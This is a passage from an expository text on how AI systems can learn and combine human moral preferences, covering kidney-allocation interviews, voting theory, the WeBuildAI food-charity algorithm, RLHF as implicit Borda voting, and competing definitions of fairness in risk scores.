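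What counts as taboo also varies with politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of student political groups about buying and selling things such as organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians barely minded. The study had only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, but it suggests a risk for surveys. Dropping everyone who refuses to answer leaves a sample of people who are unusually willing to trade. Leaving out the 22 people who gave up on the heart survey would have had this effect if any of them quit because they objected to its questions.

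A refusal may mean that the designer needs a hard limit, that the question was badly put, or that the person does not want a machine to decide. The designer has to ask which it is.

### How people chose between kidney patients

Most people will choose between patients, but their reasoning may not closely resemble a weighted sum. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of imaginary patients, who differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents, years on the waiting list and serious crimes. The first pair required a trade-off between two features the participant cared about. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people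 had changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

Ten participants used thresholds or other curved scales. For example, some counted waiting time only once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. A weighted sum can handle this if the analyst chooses the right curve. It is harder to represent the habit, which at least seven participants had, of ignoring small differences. Suppose that someone ignores any difference of less than three years in life gained and then favours whoever has waited longer:

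| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 3 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because the differences in life gained are too small to count. But she prefers A to C, because four years is too much to ignore. No set of scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. She might well revise her rule if someone showed her this circle, so the rule may be a shortcut rather than something she values.

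People also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some wanted to know about smoking or drinking because these habits might show whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for their past conduct. The two groups might choose the same patient in one case but disagree about a patient who gave up drinking ten years ago. Several participants hesitated to count dependents because this seemed unfair to people without children, and some suggested using such features only to break ties.

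Six of the 20 interviewees lacked confidence in some of their judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for these decisions, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. The interviews are better evidence of the kinds of reasoning people use than of how common each kind is, because the sample was small and the cases were deliberately hard.

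### Ten grants and two neighbourhoods

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a mathematical model of a person with several values. In their model she judges whole decision rules, and does so by several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting her family and spreading harm fairly among groups. Each priority ranks every possible rule. If $u_j(F)$ is the score of rule $F$ on priority $j$, and $\omega_j$ is that priority's weight, the total is

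$$U(F) = \sum_j \omega_j\,u_j(F).$$

Flanigan and Si use this total to measure how much a learning method loses. They do not claim that the person prefers whichever rule has the highest total.

Now suppose that a researcher asks whether the rule should choose $y$ or $y'$ in a single case $x$. On priority $j$, the advantage of $y$ is

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x\to y}) - u_j(F_{x\to y'}),$$

where $F_{x\to y}$ is the rule that chooses $y$ in this case and does whatever $F$ does in all others. If the priority is to save the most people, the advantage is the same whatever happens elsewhere. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly separable. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model and its relatives are the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never undecided.

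Many ideas of fairness are not separable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has ten repair grants to divide between two neighbourhoods, North and South. A council member wants North to get six because more people live there. For any other result, her penalty is the square of the distance from six. A survey asks her about each grant separately, but the right answer depends on where the other nine go:

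| Other grants that go to North | Penalty if this one goes to North | Penalty if it goes to South | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 36 | North |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | North |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | North |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | South |
| 9 | 16 | 9 | South |

She can't tell from the survey where the other nine grants go. There are 512 ways to assign them, and North is the better choice in 382 of them. If she considers all 512 equally likely, choosing North lowers the penalty by 2 on average. So she answers "North", and for the same reason she gives that answer for all ten grants.

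Each answer is reasonable, but an algorithm that takes them at face value will give North everything. By her own standard, that allocation has a penalty of 16, as bad as giving North only two grants. Flanigan and Si prove a similar result for two goods and two recipients. A person who wants one recipient to get slightly more than half ends up with a rule that gives that recipient both goods.

If the council member wanted North and South to get exactly five grants each, the reasons to favour one or the other would cancel out, and her answers would not show that she cared about balance. Flanigan and Si prove that this happens in general for what they call perfectly inseparable priorities. The possible rules for the other cases favour each answer equally often and by the same amount, so no method can recover the priority's weight from questions about single cases, even with unlimited answers.

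A much weaker priority may then determine the whole outcome. In one of their examples, a person divides two goods between a relative and a stranger. Suppose she puts 95% of the weight on equality and 5% on family. Giving them one good each scores 0.975, giving both to the relative scores 0.05, and giving both to the stranger scores 0. The algorithm can learn only her preference for family from her answers, so it gives both goods to the relative.

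Equal treatment raises the same difficulty. If two loan applicants differ only in race, a rule that approves the first treats them equally only if it also approves the second. Asking someone about the first applicant alone therefore cannot test whether they care about equal treatment.

These proofs assume that the person considers all possible rules for the other cases even-handedly, but real respondents may have a particular background in mind. A council member who knows that South has had nothing for years may answer "South" every time, and an algorithm could misread those answers too. One natural remedy is to describe the background, for instance by telling her that seven of the other nine grants have gone to North. Another is to ask about overall results, as in the heart survey's questions about transplant rates for patients from poor communities. But overall results can hide unequal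 treatment, because two groups may have the same approval rate even if the rule treats matching applicants differently.

### Being torn and not minding

A person may be unable to choose even when every priority is separable. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for each of two options, giving $s^+$ and $s^-$. The person is indifferent if $s^+ + s^-$ is below a threshold. She is conflicted if the sum is above the threshold but the difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$ is too small a share of it. Otherwise she has a preference.

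For example, suppose both thresholds are 0.25. If the evidence is 0.08 for one option and 0.03 for the other, the total is 0.11, so she is indifferent. If it is 0.45 and 0.40, the total is 0.85 and the difference is about 6% of the total, so she is conflicted. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

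Flanigan and Si reanalysed the interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 participants. Eight of them showed it in at least two of the three comparisons. The definition of indecision included phrases like "I guess" and "probably", so some of these participants may just have been speaking politely.

To find out how much harm forced answers can do, Flanigan and Si simulated people with 40 different sets of weights on five features. The learning algorithm assumed the Bradley-Terry model, but the simulated people did something else whenever they were undecided. The table gives the resulting losses as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices available:

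| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so an organisation that makes many routine decisions might accept them. The worst cases are more serious, especially for the person who gets the wrong decision. The weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if the organisation publishes them as a statement of its values.

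Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say they were undecided. This made learning much faster. At moderate levels of indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 (on a scale where 2 is the maximum) after about 25 questions. With forced answers that followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, and when the algorithm discarded undecided answers, it was 0.34. Asking whether people were indifferent or conflicted added almost nothing. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided most of the time.

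Indecision is informative. If someone cannot choose between 10 extra years for a parent and 20 for a person without children, her weights must make the two options nearly equal, whereas a choice would show only which one she prefers.

But the simulation favours this method. The algorithm was given the form of the model that produced the answers, and the simulated people never made a mistake in reporting indifference. Real people might say "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The algorithm also chose its own questions, and the benefit could be smaller with a fixed questionnaire. Offering "undecided" as an answer still seems worthwhile, since it takes little effort and avoids recording an arbitrary choice as a preference.

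Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning those descriptions into formulas, and then using comparisons to find the weights. The council member could say that she wants a roughly proportional split, and the algorithm would interpret her ten answers accordingly. They have not tested this, and turning words into formulas may be difficult. "Save the most people" could mean doing so as often as possible or ruling out any decision that saves fewer. Finding the weights of perfectly inseparable priorities would still require other kinds of questions.

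### Hard choices as matters for deliberation

In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) doubt that better questions are enough. They apply Chang's idea of parity to groups of stakeholders and argue that people should settle such choices by deliberation while a system is being built. They argue that learning preferences suits the view that a right answer exists but the designer does not yet know it. If values have no common measure, people also need a way to refuse the designer's description of the problem. If the trouble is that words like "fair" are vague, communities have to work out what they mean by them.

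Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give stakeholders ways to object at every stage, from defining the problem to running the finished system. An early decision about which features to include can matter more than the weight any feature later receives. For instance, once designers include criminal records among a kidney patient's features, a survey can measure how much people care about them, but participants who think the records should not count can only ignore them when choosing. If people still disagree about which features to use, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to still have the option of not building the system.

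Their use of parity is less convincing. Workers may clearly prefer one wage and owners another, with nobody finding the options hard to compare. Chang's idea does not explain how to resolve this conflict between people. Deliberation does not remove Jensen's problem either, because if the group builds the system, somebody still has to turn the group's conclusion into a rule that ranks the options. But deliberation lets the people affected discuss the whole rule, including the pattern that ten separate grants would produce.

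### Whether a single scale is possible

If a person can rank a finite set of decision rules without gaps or circles, a single scale for them exists, because an analyst can number the rules in order. The council member has such a scale, since her penalty puts every way of dividing the grants in order. The survey missed it because each question covered only one grant.

Someone who ignores small differences between patients has circular preferences, and a manager who accepts the small-improvement argument has incomplete ones. Better questions may persuade the first person to revise her rule and may narrow the gap in the manager's preferences, but nobody has shown that they can always close that gap. Flanigan and Si's simulations cannot settle this, because every simulated person started with exact weights. Their model also treats all priorities alike, with no separate category for taboos, so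 it does not cover the people who refused to compare a child's life with money.

A gap in a manager's answers matters only when it affects the decision. An algorithm could keep every set of weights that fits her answers, act when they all favour the same option, and pass the other cases to her. In Foster and Rawski's wage example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to the lowest wage under plain addition, and reversing them leads to the highest. The manager's answers might fit both sets, and averaging them would produce a tie. She would then have to choose the wage herself. Any weight the firm wrote down afterwards would record a decision she had just made and might not have been able to report the day before.

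## Combining the preferences of several groups

A manager who is torn between two wages can choose one herself, but a firm that wants its employees, its customers and the public to choose together needs a way to turn their preferences into one decision. Economists and computer scientists call this aggregation. The many methods of aggregation can produce different decisions from the same preferences.

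### Three groups and three winners

Suppose a firm has money for one of three things: higher wages (A), lower prices (B) or cleaner air around its factory (C). Employees rank them A, B, C, with B above C because lower prices bring in orders. Customers rank them B, C, A, and the public ranks them C, A, B. If each group has one vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Every group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences are circular.

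The firm could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. The option held back for the second vote then always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome. Giving some groups more votes than others doesn't help either, because any two groups can still outvote the third as long as each group has less than half of the votes.

Now suppose that the firm gives employees 40% of the votes, customers 35% and the public 25%, and that it also knows how much each group would gain, on a scale from 0 to 10:

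| Group | Share of votes | A: wages | B: prices | C: clean air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 40% | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Customers | 35% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Public | 25% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the firm raises wages. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it last. For every 100 votes, A gets 105 points, B gets 110 and C gets 85, so the firm cuts prices. If the firm instead averages the gains, weighted by vote share, A scores 4.25, B 5.10 and C 5.65, so it cleans the air.

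The arithmetic behind each of these results is correct. Counting first choices ignores everything below the top of a ranking. The Borda count rewards options that few people put last, and averaging lets a strong preference outweigh several weak ones. A firm that picks one of these methods therefore decides which features of people's preferences should count.

### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's sum

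The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty affects every method that uses only rankings. He considered methods that turn individual rankings into a collective one, and set four conditions:

1. The method works for any rankings people may have, and always produces a complete ranking without circles.
2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
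3. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no method meets all four conditions. Majority voting breaks the first, as the circle shows. The Borda count breaks the third. If the three groups have equal votes, each option gets three points, so wages and prices tie. If the firm drops clean air from the list, wages beat prices by two points to one. The choice between wages and prices therefore depends on whether the person who draws up the list includes clean air.

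Voting can still work despite Arrow's theorem, which shows only that some combinations of rankings cause problems. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, majority preferences never form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Foster and Rawski's four wages lie on such a line, so a vote on them could well avoid cycles. Cycles are more likely when different kinds of benefit compete for the same money.

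Arrow's conditions also leave no room for how strongly people feel. John Harsanyi, another economist, brought this in with a theorem he published in 1955. He assumed that each person chooses between risky prospects by their expected payoff (or utility), that society's choices follow the same principle with the same probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. Society's ranking must then follow a weighted sum,

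$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n,$$

where $U_i$ is the utility of person $i$ and $a_i$ is her weight. If society also prefers any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, it can give every person a positive weight.

This is the best theoretical argument for a formula that adds up stakeholders' gains, but it does not supply the weights. A person's choices reveal her utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit, so doubling all her utilities and halving her weight leaves the total unchanged. The table's scales all end at 10, which hides this problem by treating the move from worst option to best as equally important to all three groups. If wages matter twice as much to employees as prices do to customers, the employees' row should read 20, 8 and 0. Option A then has the highest score, 8.25.

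Someone therefore has to compare gains between people. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. Many economists of his time denied that such comparisons had any scientific basis. Either way, more data on each group's own choices would not show how one group's gains compare with another's.

Harsanyi's assumption about society is open to question too. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it makes society indifferent between giving a good outright to one of two equally deserving people and tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Scharding's lottery for self-driving cars depends on the same intuition.

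### How a food charity put its decisions to a vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each of its dispatchers had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever organisation came to mind, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places might have meant longer drives, and the staff did not know how to balance need against the length of the drive.

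For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved build an algorithm for these decisions. They recruited three staff members and six to eight participants each from the recipient organisations, the volunteers and the donors. Counting one couple as a single participant, there were 23 in total, and 15 completed all the individual sessions.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, poverty rate, income, access to food, and the donations they had already received. The researchers fitted weights to each person's answers with a model like Bradley and Terry's, except that its errors follow a bell curve. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, which gave points to each factor. They then saw the fitted model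 and their own rules, along with the cases where the two disagreed, and chose one to represent them.

Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose the rules they had written. Fourteen of them also answered 50 new questions, and on average the learned models predicted 83% of those answers and the written rules 78%. One manager kept his own rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, although his learned model predicted 90%, because he believed that policy should come from principles and not from reactions to individual cases.

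The two methods could also bring out different values in the same person. One of the charity's decision-makers prioritised poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical.

All but one participant thought the groups should have unequal votes. Averaging their suggestions gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly everyone gave the staff the most votes because the staff saw the whole operation, and even donors gave donors few. Members of each group shared its votes equally, so the three employees had about 15% each and the eight recipient organisations had 3% each.

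When a donation comes in, every person's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. An organisation in position $k$ out of $m$ gets $m-k$ points from that model, multiplied by the person's votes. The software adds up the points and shows a dispatcher the top twelve, with the average ranking from each stakeholder group. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Participants liked this because a dispatcher might know something that is missing from the model, such as who makes peach pies.

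Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
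| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poorer areas without making the drives longer. The vote explains only part of this improvement. Choosing organisations at random would have given a Gini index of 32, which is even more equal, so any method that didn't depend on a dispatcher's memory would probably have spread the food more widely. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence of the participants' influence, because random choice would only have matched the organisations' average poverty rate. The simulation also applied only some of the limits that real dispatchers face. It allowed for opening hours and types of food but not for organisations turning donations down, so the shorter distances might not hold in practice.

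In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's openness had made them trust the algorithm and the charity more or see them as fairer. Eight came to view the charity more favourably. One volunteer trusted it less because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. Staff found that volunteers cared less about travel time than they had assumed. The participants had volunteered and had a say, so their reactions do not show whether anyone else would trust the result.

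### Cars, kidneys and petrol

WeBuildAI grew out of a proposal by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They used data from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had chosen what a self-driving car should do in an accident. Their method fits a model to each person's choices, averages the models' weights to get one model of society, and uses that model to pick an option in new dilemmas. They proved that, under this model, a broad class of voting rules would all pick the option with the highest average score.

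The choice of voting rule looks unimportant here only because averaging people's models has already combined most of their preferences. The averaged model treats society as one typical person whose choices vary at random, so it cannot represent three groups whose votes form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The food charity's algorithm avoids this problem by keeping everyone's model separate until the vote, which is practical with 23 people but harder with a million.

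*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, uses people's judgements only to break ties. A kidney exchange swaps donors between patients whose own willing donors are incompatible, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Often several sets of swaps allow the same number. Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into weights. The algorithm uses the weights to choose between the tied sets, so they change who gets a kidney without reducing the number of transplants. The weights can still leave some kinds of patients worse off, and the patients did not set them.

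Vincent Conitzer, Markus Brill and Rupert Freeman proposed asking for the exchange rates themselves in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015). For example, people might say how many bags of landfill waste are as bad as burning a gallon of petrol. Combining their answers is harder than it looks. Suppose that three people compare what a dollar is worth to different groups:

| Person | One employee dollar in customer dollars | One customer dollar in shareholder dollars | One employee dollar in shareholder dollars |
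|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each person's answers are consistent, since the first two numbers multiply to give the third. The medians are inconsistent, because the first two multiply to four but the third is three. An algorithm that used them would value an employee's dollar at three shareholder dollars if it compared the two directly, and at four if it compared them through customers. Some ways of averaging the numbers keep them consistent, but they may give extreme answers more influence, which someone might have chosen the median to avoid.

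### Pooled comparisons as a hidden vote

Many developers combine preferences without an explicit vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, they pool comparisons from many people and fit a single Bradley-Terry model to them. The model was designed for the choices of one person who sometimes makes mistakes, so it treats disagreement between people as one person's inconsistency.

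Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure ranks options by the Borda count. When the model fits the comparisons as well as it can, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. If people have compared every pair equally often, an option with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the options by their actual wins, which is the Borda order.

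If employees, customers and the public supply equal numbers of comparisons in the wage example, each option wins half of its contests. The model then gives all three options the same score, as if the groups were indifferent, even though each has strong preferences. If the groups supply unequal numbers, the group that supplies the most comparisons gets the most votes. A firm that collects 1,000 comparisons from employees and 50 from neighbours gives employees twenty times as many votes, perhaps unintentionally.

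Comparisons also fail to record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that could mention a grant for low-income students. Most of its customers are well off and would rather see something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that the information slightly annoys 80 students out of 100, who lose one point each, and helps the other 20, who gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 320 points, but it loses 80 of the 100 comparisons, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no way of processing such comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can reliably reveal which option gives people more on average.

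They also tested what happens when raters apply different standards. Raters had picked the more helpful chatbot answer in one set of comparisons and the less harmful one in another. Using requests written to get round a chatbot's safeguards, they then checked how often each trained model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness, 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. A version that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and judged it by the low end of that range, cut the rate to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Judging by the low end means that a very low score on either standard can almost veto an answer. This worked well here, but it is another voting rule, and a firm that used it for stakeholders would be siding with the group that had most to lose.

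Borda voting also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. With votes of 40%, 35% and 25%, the public's last choice, lower prices, won. If the public pretends to prefer wages to clean air, wages win by 130 points to 110, and the public gets its second choice. Lee and colleagues think such tactics are unlikely at the food charity, because each person's model is used in many decisions that nobody can foresee. That is plausible for 23 people ranking hundreds of organisations, but less so for a union and a trade association that face the same few choices every year.

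### What pooling can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed that the model could give each option any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the narrower case where the score is a weighted sum of an option's features. They show that standard training then fails two basic tests. It can rank one option above another that every voter prefers. It can also depart from the ranking that a majority supports on every pair of options, even when a weighted sum could reproduce that ranking.

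An invented case shows how the restriction causes trouble. A firm considers three plans:

| Plan | Extra pay per worker, in thousands of dollars | Units of pollution removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Every voter wants less pollution but cares more about pay. Sixty per cent want higher pay and rank the plans 3, 2, 1, while 40% want lower costs and rank them 1, 2, 3, so every comparison splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting model gives equal value to the steps from plan 1 to plan 2 and from plan 2 to plan 3. But the second step adds twice as much pay and also removes pollution, so the model can make the steps equal only by giving the removal of pollution a negative weight (about −0.27, compared with 0.27 for pay). Given two new plans with the same pay, the algorithm would choose the one with more pollution, although every voter would prefer the other.

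Ge and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even between options that people have ranked. They also construct a rule that passes both tests, which respects every unanimous preference and otherwise relies on head-to-head majorities. They don't establish how often these failures occur. A large neural network that learns its own features has more freedom than a weighted sum, so it may avoid many of them, but organisations that want a short, readable list of weights can't rely on this.

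How much people could lose on average is the subject of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person follows her own Bradley-Terry model, with a number $\beta$ that measures how reliably she picks what she values more. If each person answers only one question, every method has a distortion of at least

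$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

When $\beta$ is 1, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the formula gives 1.08. When $\beta$ is 5, they pick it more than 99% of the time, and the formula gives 2.53. People may then get only about 40% of the utility they could have had. Better choosers can fare worse because perfectly consistent choices reveal less about the strength of a preference, as with the manager who answered questions about pay plans.

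Pooling does worse than this limit. For large $\beta$, the Borda count's distortion is at least about twice the minimum. Developers also usually keep a fine-tuned model close to the original one, and under that constraint the loss from standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without bound if the compared pairs are badly chosen. These are worst cases, and results may be much better with ordinary data.

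Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It corresponds to an older voting rule, maximal lotteries, which picks an option at random with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average. With the vote shares in the wage example, it would choose wages 50% of the time, prices 20% and clean air 30%. A chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times can easily vary its answers like this, but a firm would find it harder to explain to its employees that a random draw had decided against their pay rise.

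### Keeping the groups apart

Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same thing. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single system that can respond differently to different groups, even when one person belongs to several. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treated everyone alike. This approach suits coffee and chatbots, but a firm cannot give each group its own level of pollution, because its customers' children and its workers' children breathe the same air around the factory.

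*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that learns a shared measure of each value and the weights that different people put on those values. Each member of a society compares pairs of possible behaviours, such as two ways of driving to a destination. They say which behaviour better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns the shared measures from the first kind of comparison and the weights from the second. It sorts people into clusters with similar weights and learns a suitable policy for each cluster.

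The researchers tested this on agents that simulated people. In a firefighting scenario, 15 agents had five different ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The algorithm found four clusters in eight of ten runs and all five in the other two. Its clusters matched about 97% of the agents' preferences on test questions, compared with 92% for an earlier method. In a driving scenario, where agents had 14 different ways of weighing three values, it found only four to six clusters and matched about 91% of preferences.

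Such a map might be more useful to a board than a single average, because it shows how many distinct positions there are and who holds them. But it depends on people nearly agreeing about what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as a field where this is realistic. Workers and owners, however, may disagree about what counts as a fair wage as well as about how much fairness matters. And when a decision has to apply to everyone, the firm still has to choose between the clusters or combine them, which is the same voting problem with fewer voters.

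### Who decides who votes

Anyone using these methods must first decide who will take part and what they may influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on projects that involved stakeholders in designing an AI system, and drew on interviews with 12 of the researchers behind them. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. None let them decide against using AI, though this is partly because the review covered only AI projects, which excluded any that had dropped the idea. Of the 68 projects that asked about people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

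The criticism that participation settles only minor matters is therefore fair for most of these projects. The food charity's algorithm does better, since participants set the weights that drive its recommendations and the number of votes each group gets. But the researchers chose which factors people could weigh, taking those that had come up most often in earlier interviews and for which they had reliable data. Participants could not give any weight to an important factor if it was hard to measure.

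In 74 of the 80 projects, the project's leaders picked the participants, often by approaching whoever was easy to reach. One researcher admitted to Delgado and colleagues that this had left out the people the project was meant to benefit. The same happened in Pittsburgh, where food pantry clients had no vote in the algorithm for sharing out donations, while the charity's three employees had 46% of the votes. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017) had interviewed five clients about fair ways to share out donations for an earlier study, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The later algorithm's designers reasoned that clients seldom know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so the staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

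The participants chose those shares themselves, but the charity had invited them by emailing its own contacts, and other participants might have divided the votes differently. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because somebody must first decide who may take part in that vote. A common proposal is to include everyone the decision affects. This would include the clients, but it leaves open how many votes they should have compared with a driver or a shop, and who should speak for people not yet born.

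An organisation can at least find out when the division of votes matters. In the wage example, lower prices win the Borda count by 110 points to 105. If the firm moves two percentage points of the vote from customers to employees, higher wages win by 109 to 108. Before using such an algorithm, a firm could rerun its past decisions under every division of votes that its stakeholders consider reasonable. They needn't agree on the shares if the result stays the same, but if it changes, whoever sets the shares is making the decision. Even an electorate that everybody accepts may not be able to settle a moral question by voting.

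## Moral questions on which society disagrees

Voting suits some disagreements better than others. In Foster and Rawski's wage example, employees may want the highest wage and shareholders the lowest simply because each group wants the money. Their interests conflict, and that conflict could remain even if they agreed about which wage was fair.

People with nothing at stake can also disagree about what wage a firm should pay. One retired judge may think the firm owes its workers a share of what they produce, while another thinks any wage they freely accept is fair. Shareholders can settle a conflict of interests by paying employees a bonus to accept a lower wage, but paying the first judge to call that wage fair would be a bribe.

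What a person wants can differ from what they think is right, but a voting rule counts both kinds of answer in the same way. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes studies of nearly 2,000 people who thought that a self-driving car ought to value its passengers and pedestrians equally, but who would have preferred to buy one that put the passengers first. A survey for an algorithm therefore has to make clear whether respondents should say what they want or what they think is right.

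### Disputes that do not end

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes over what is right or good never end, even though all sides have respectable arguments and evidence. These disputes concern concepts such as art and democracy, which he called essentially contested. Such a concept stands for something people value, with several parts that they can rank in different orders without contradicting themselves. The valued thing can also change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others use the concept differently and has some understanding of why.

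Gallie's example is a bowling championship without points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and others on direction or spin, and each team's supporters call it the true champion. Gallie argued that the teams are competing for the same title, not playing different games, if they all learned from an earlier team that everyone admires. Their disagreement is then about what made that team good, so separate words for fast bowling and straight bowling would not settle it.

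Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describes a disagreement among doctors about whether professionalism is mainly about autonomy or accountability to the public. Both sides claim the physician William Osler as a forerunner. Bowker argues that neither side is factually wrong, because ranking these goods is a moral judgement.

A "fair balance" among stakeholders seems to be a concept of this kind. Need, contribution and equal treatment all bear on fairness, and informed people rank them differently. But not every long dispute is a contested judgement. Gallie accepted that some endless arguments come from confusion or self-interest, and the dispute over police bullets in Denver came partly from a factual mistake that the experts' ratings corrected. It makes sense to look for such mistakes before concluding that a disagreement is moral.

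### Two meanings of a fair risk score

Fairness is a good test because researchers have defined it precisely in several ways. In parts of the United States, judges see a score estimating how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, and may use it to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed one such score, COMPAS, in a Florida county. As Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* explains, they found that among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as high risk, compared with 24% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same risk rating had the same rearrest rate.

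Both findings can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 out of 1,000 people in group A would be rearrested, and 200 out of 1,000 in group B. An algorithm flags some people in each group as high risk. The last two columns compare two ways of treating group B:

| | Group A | Group B, flag means the same | Group B, error rates are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be rearrested | 500 | 200 | 200 |
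| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Share of flagged people who would be rearrested | 75% | 75% | 43% |
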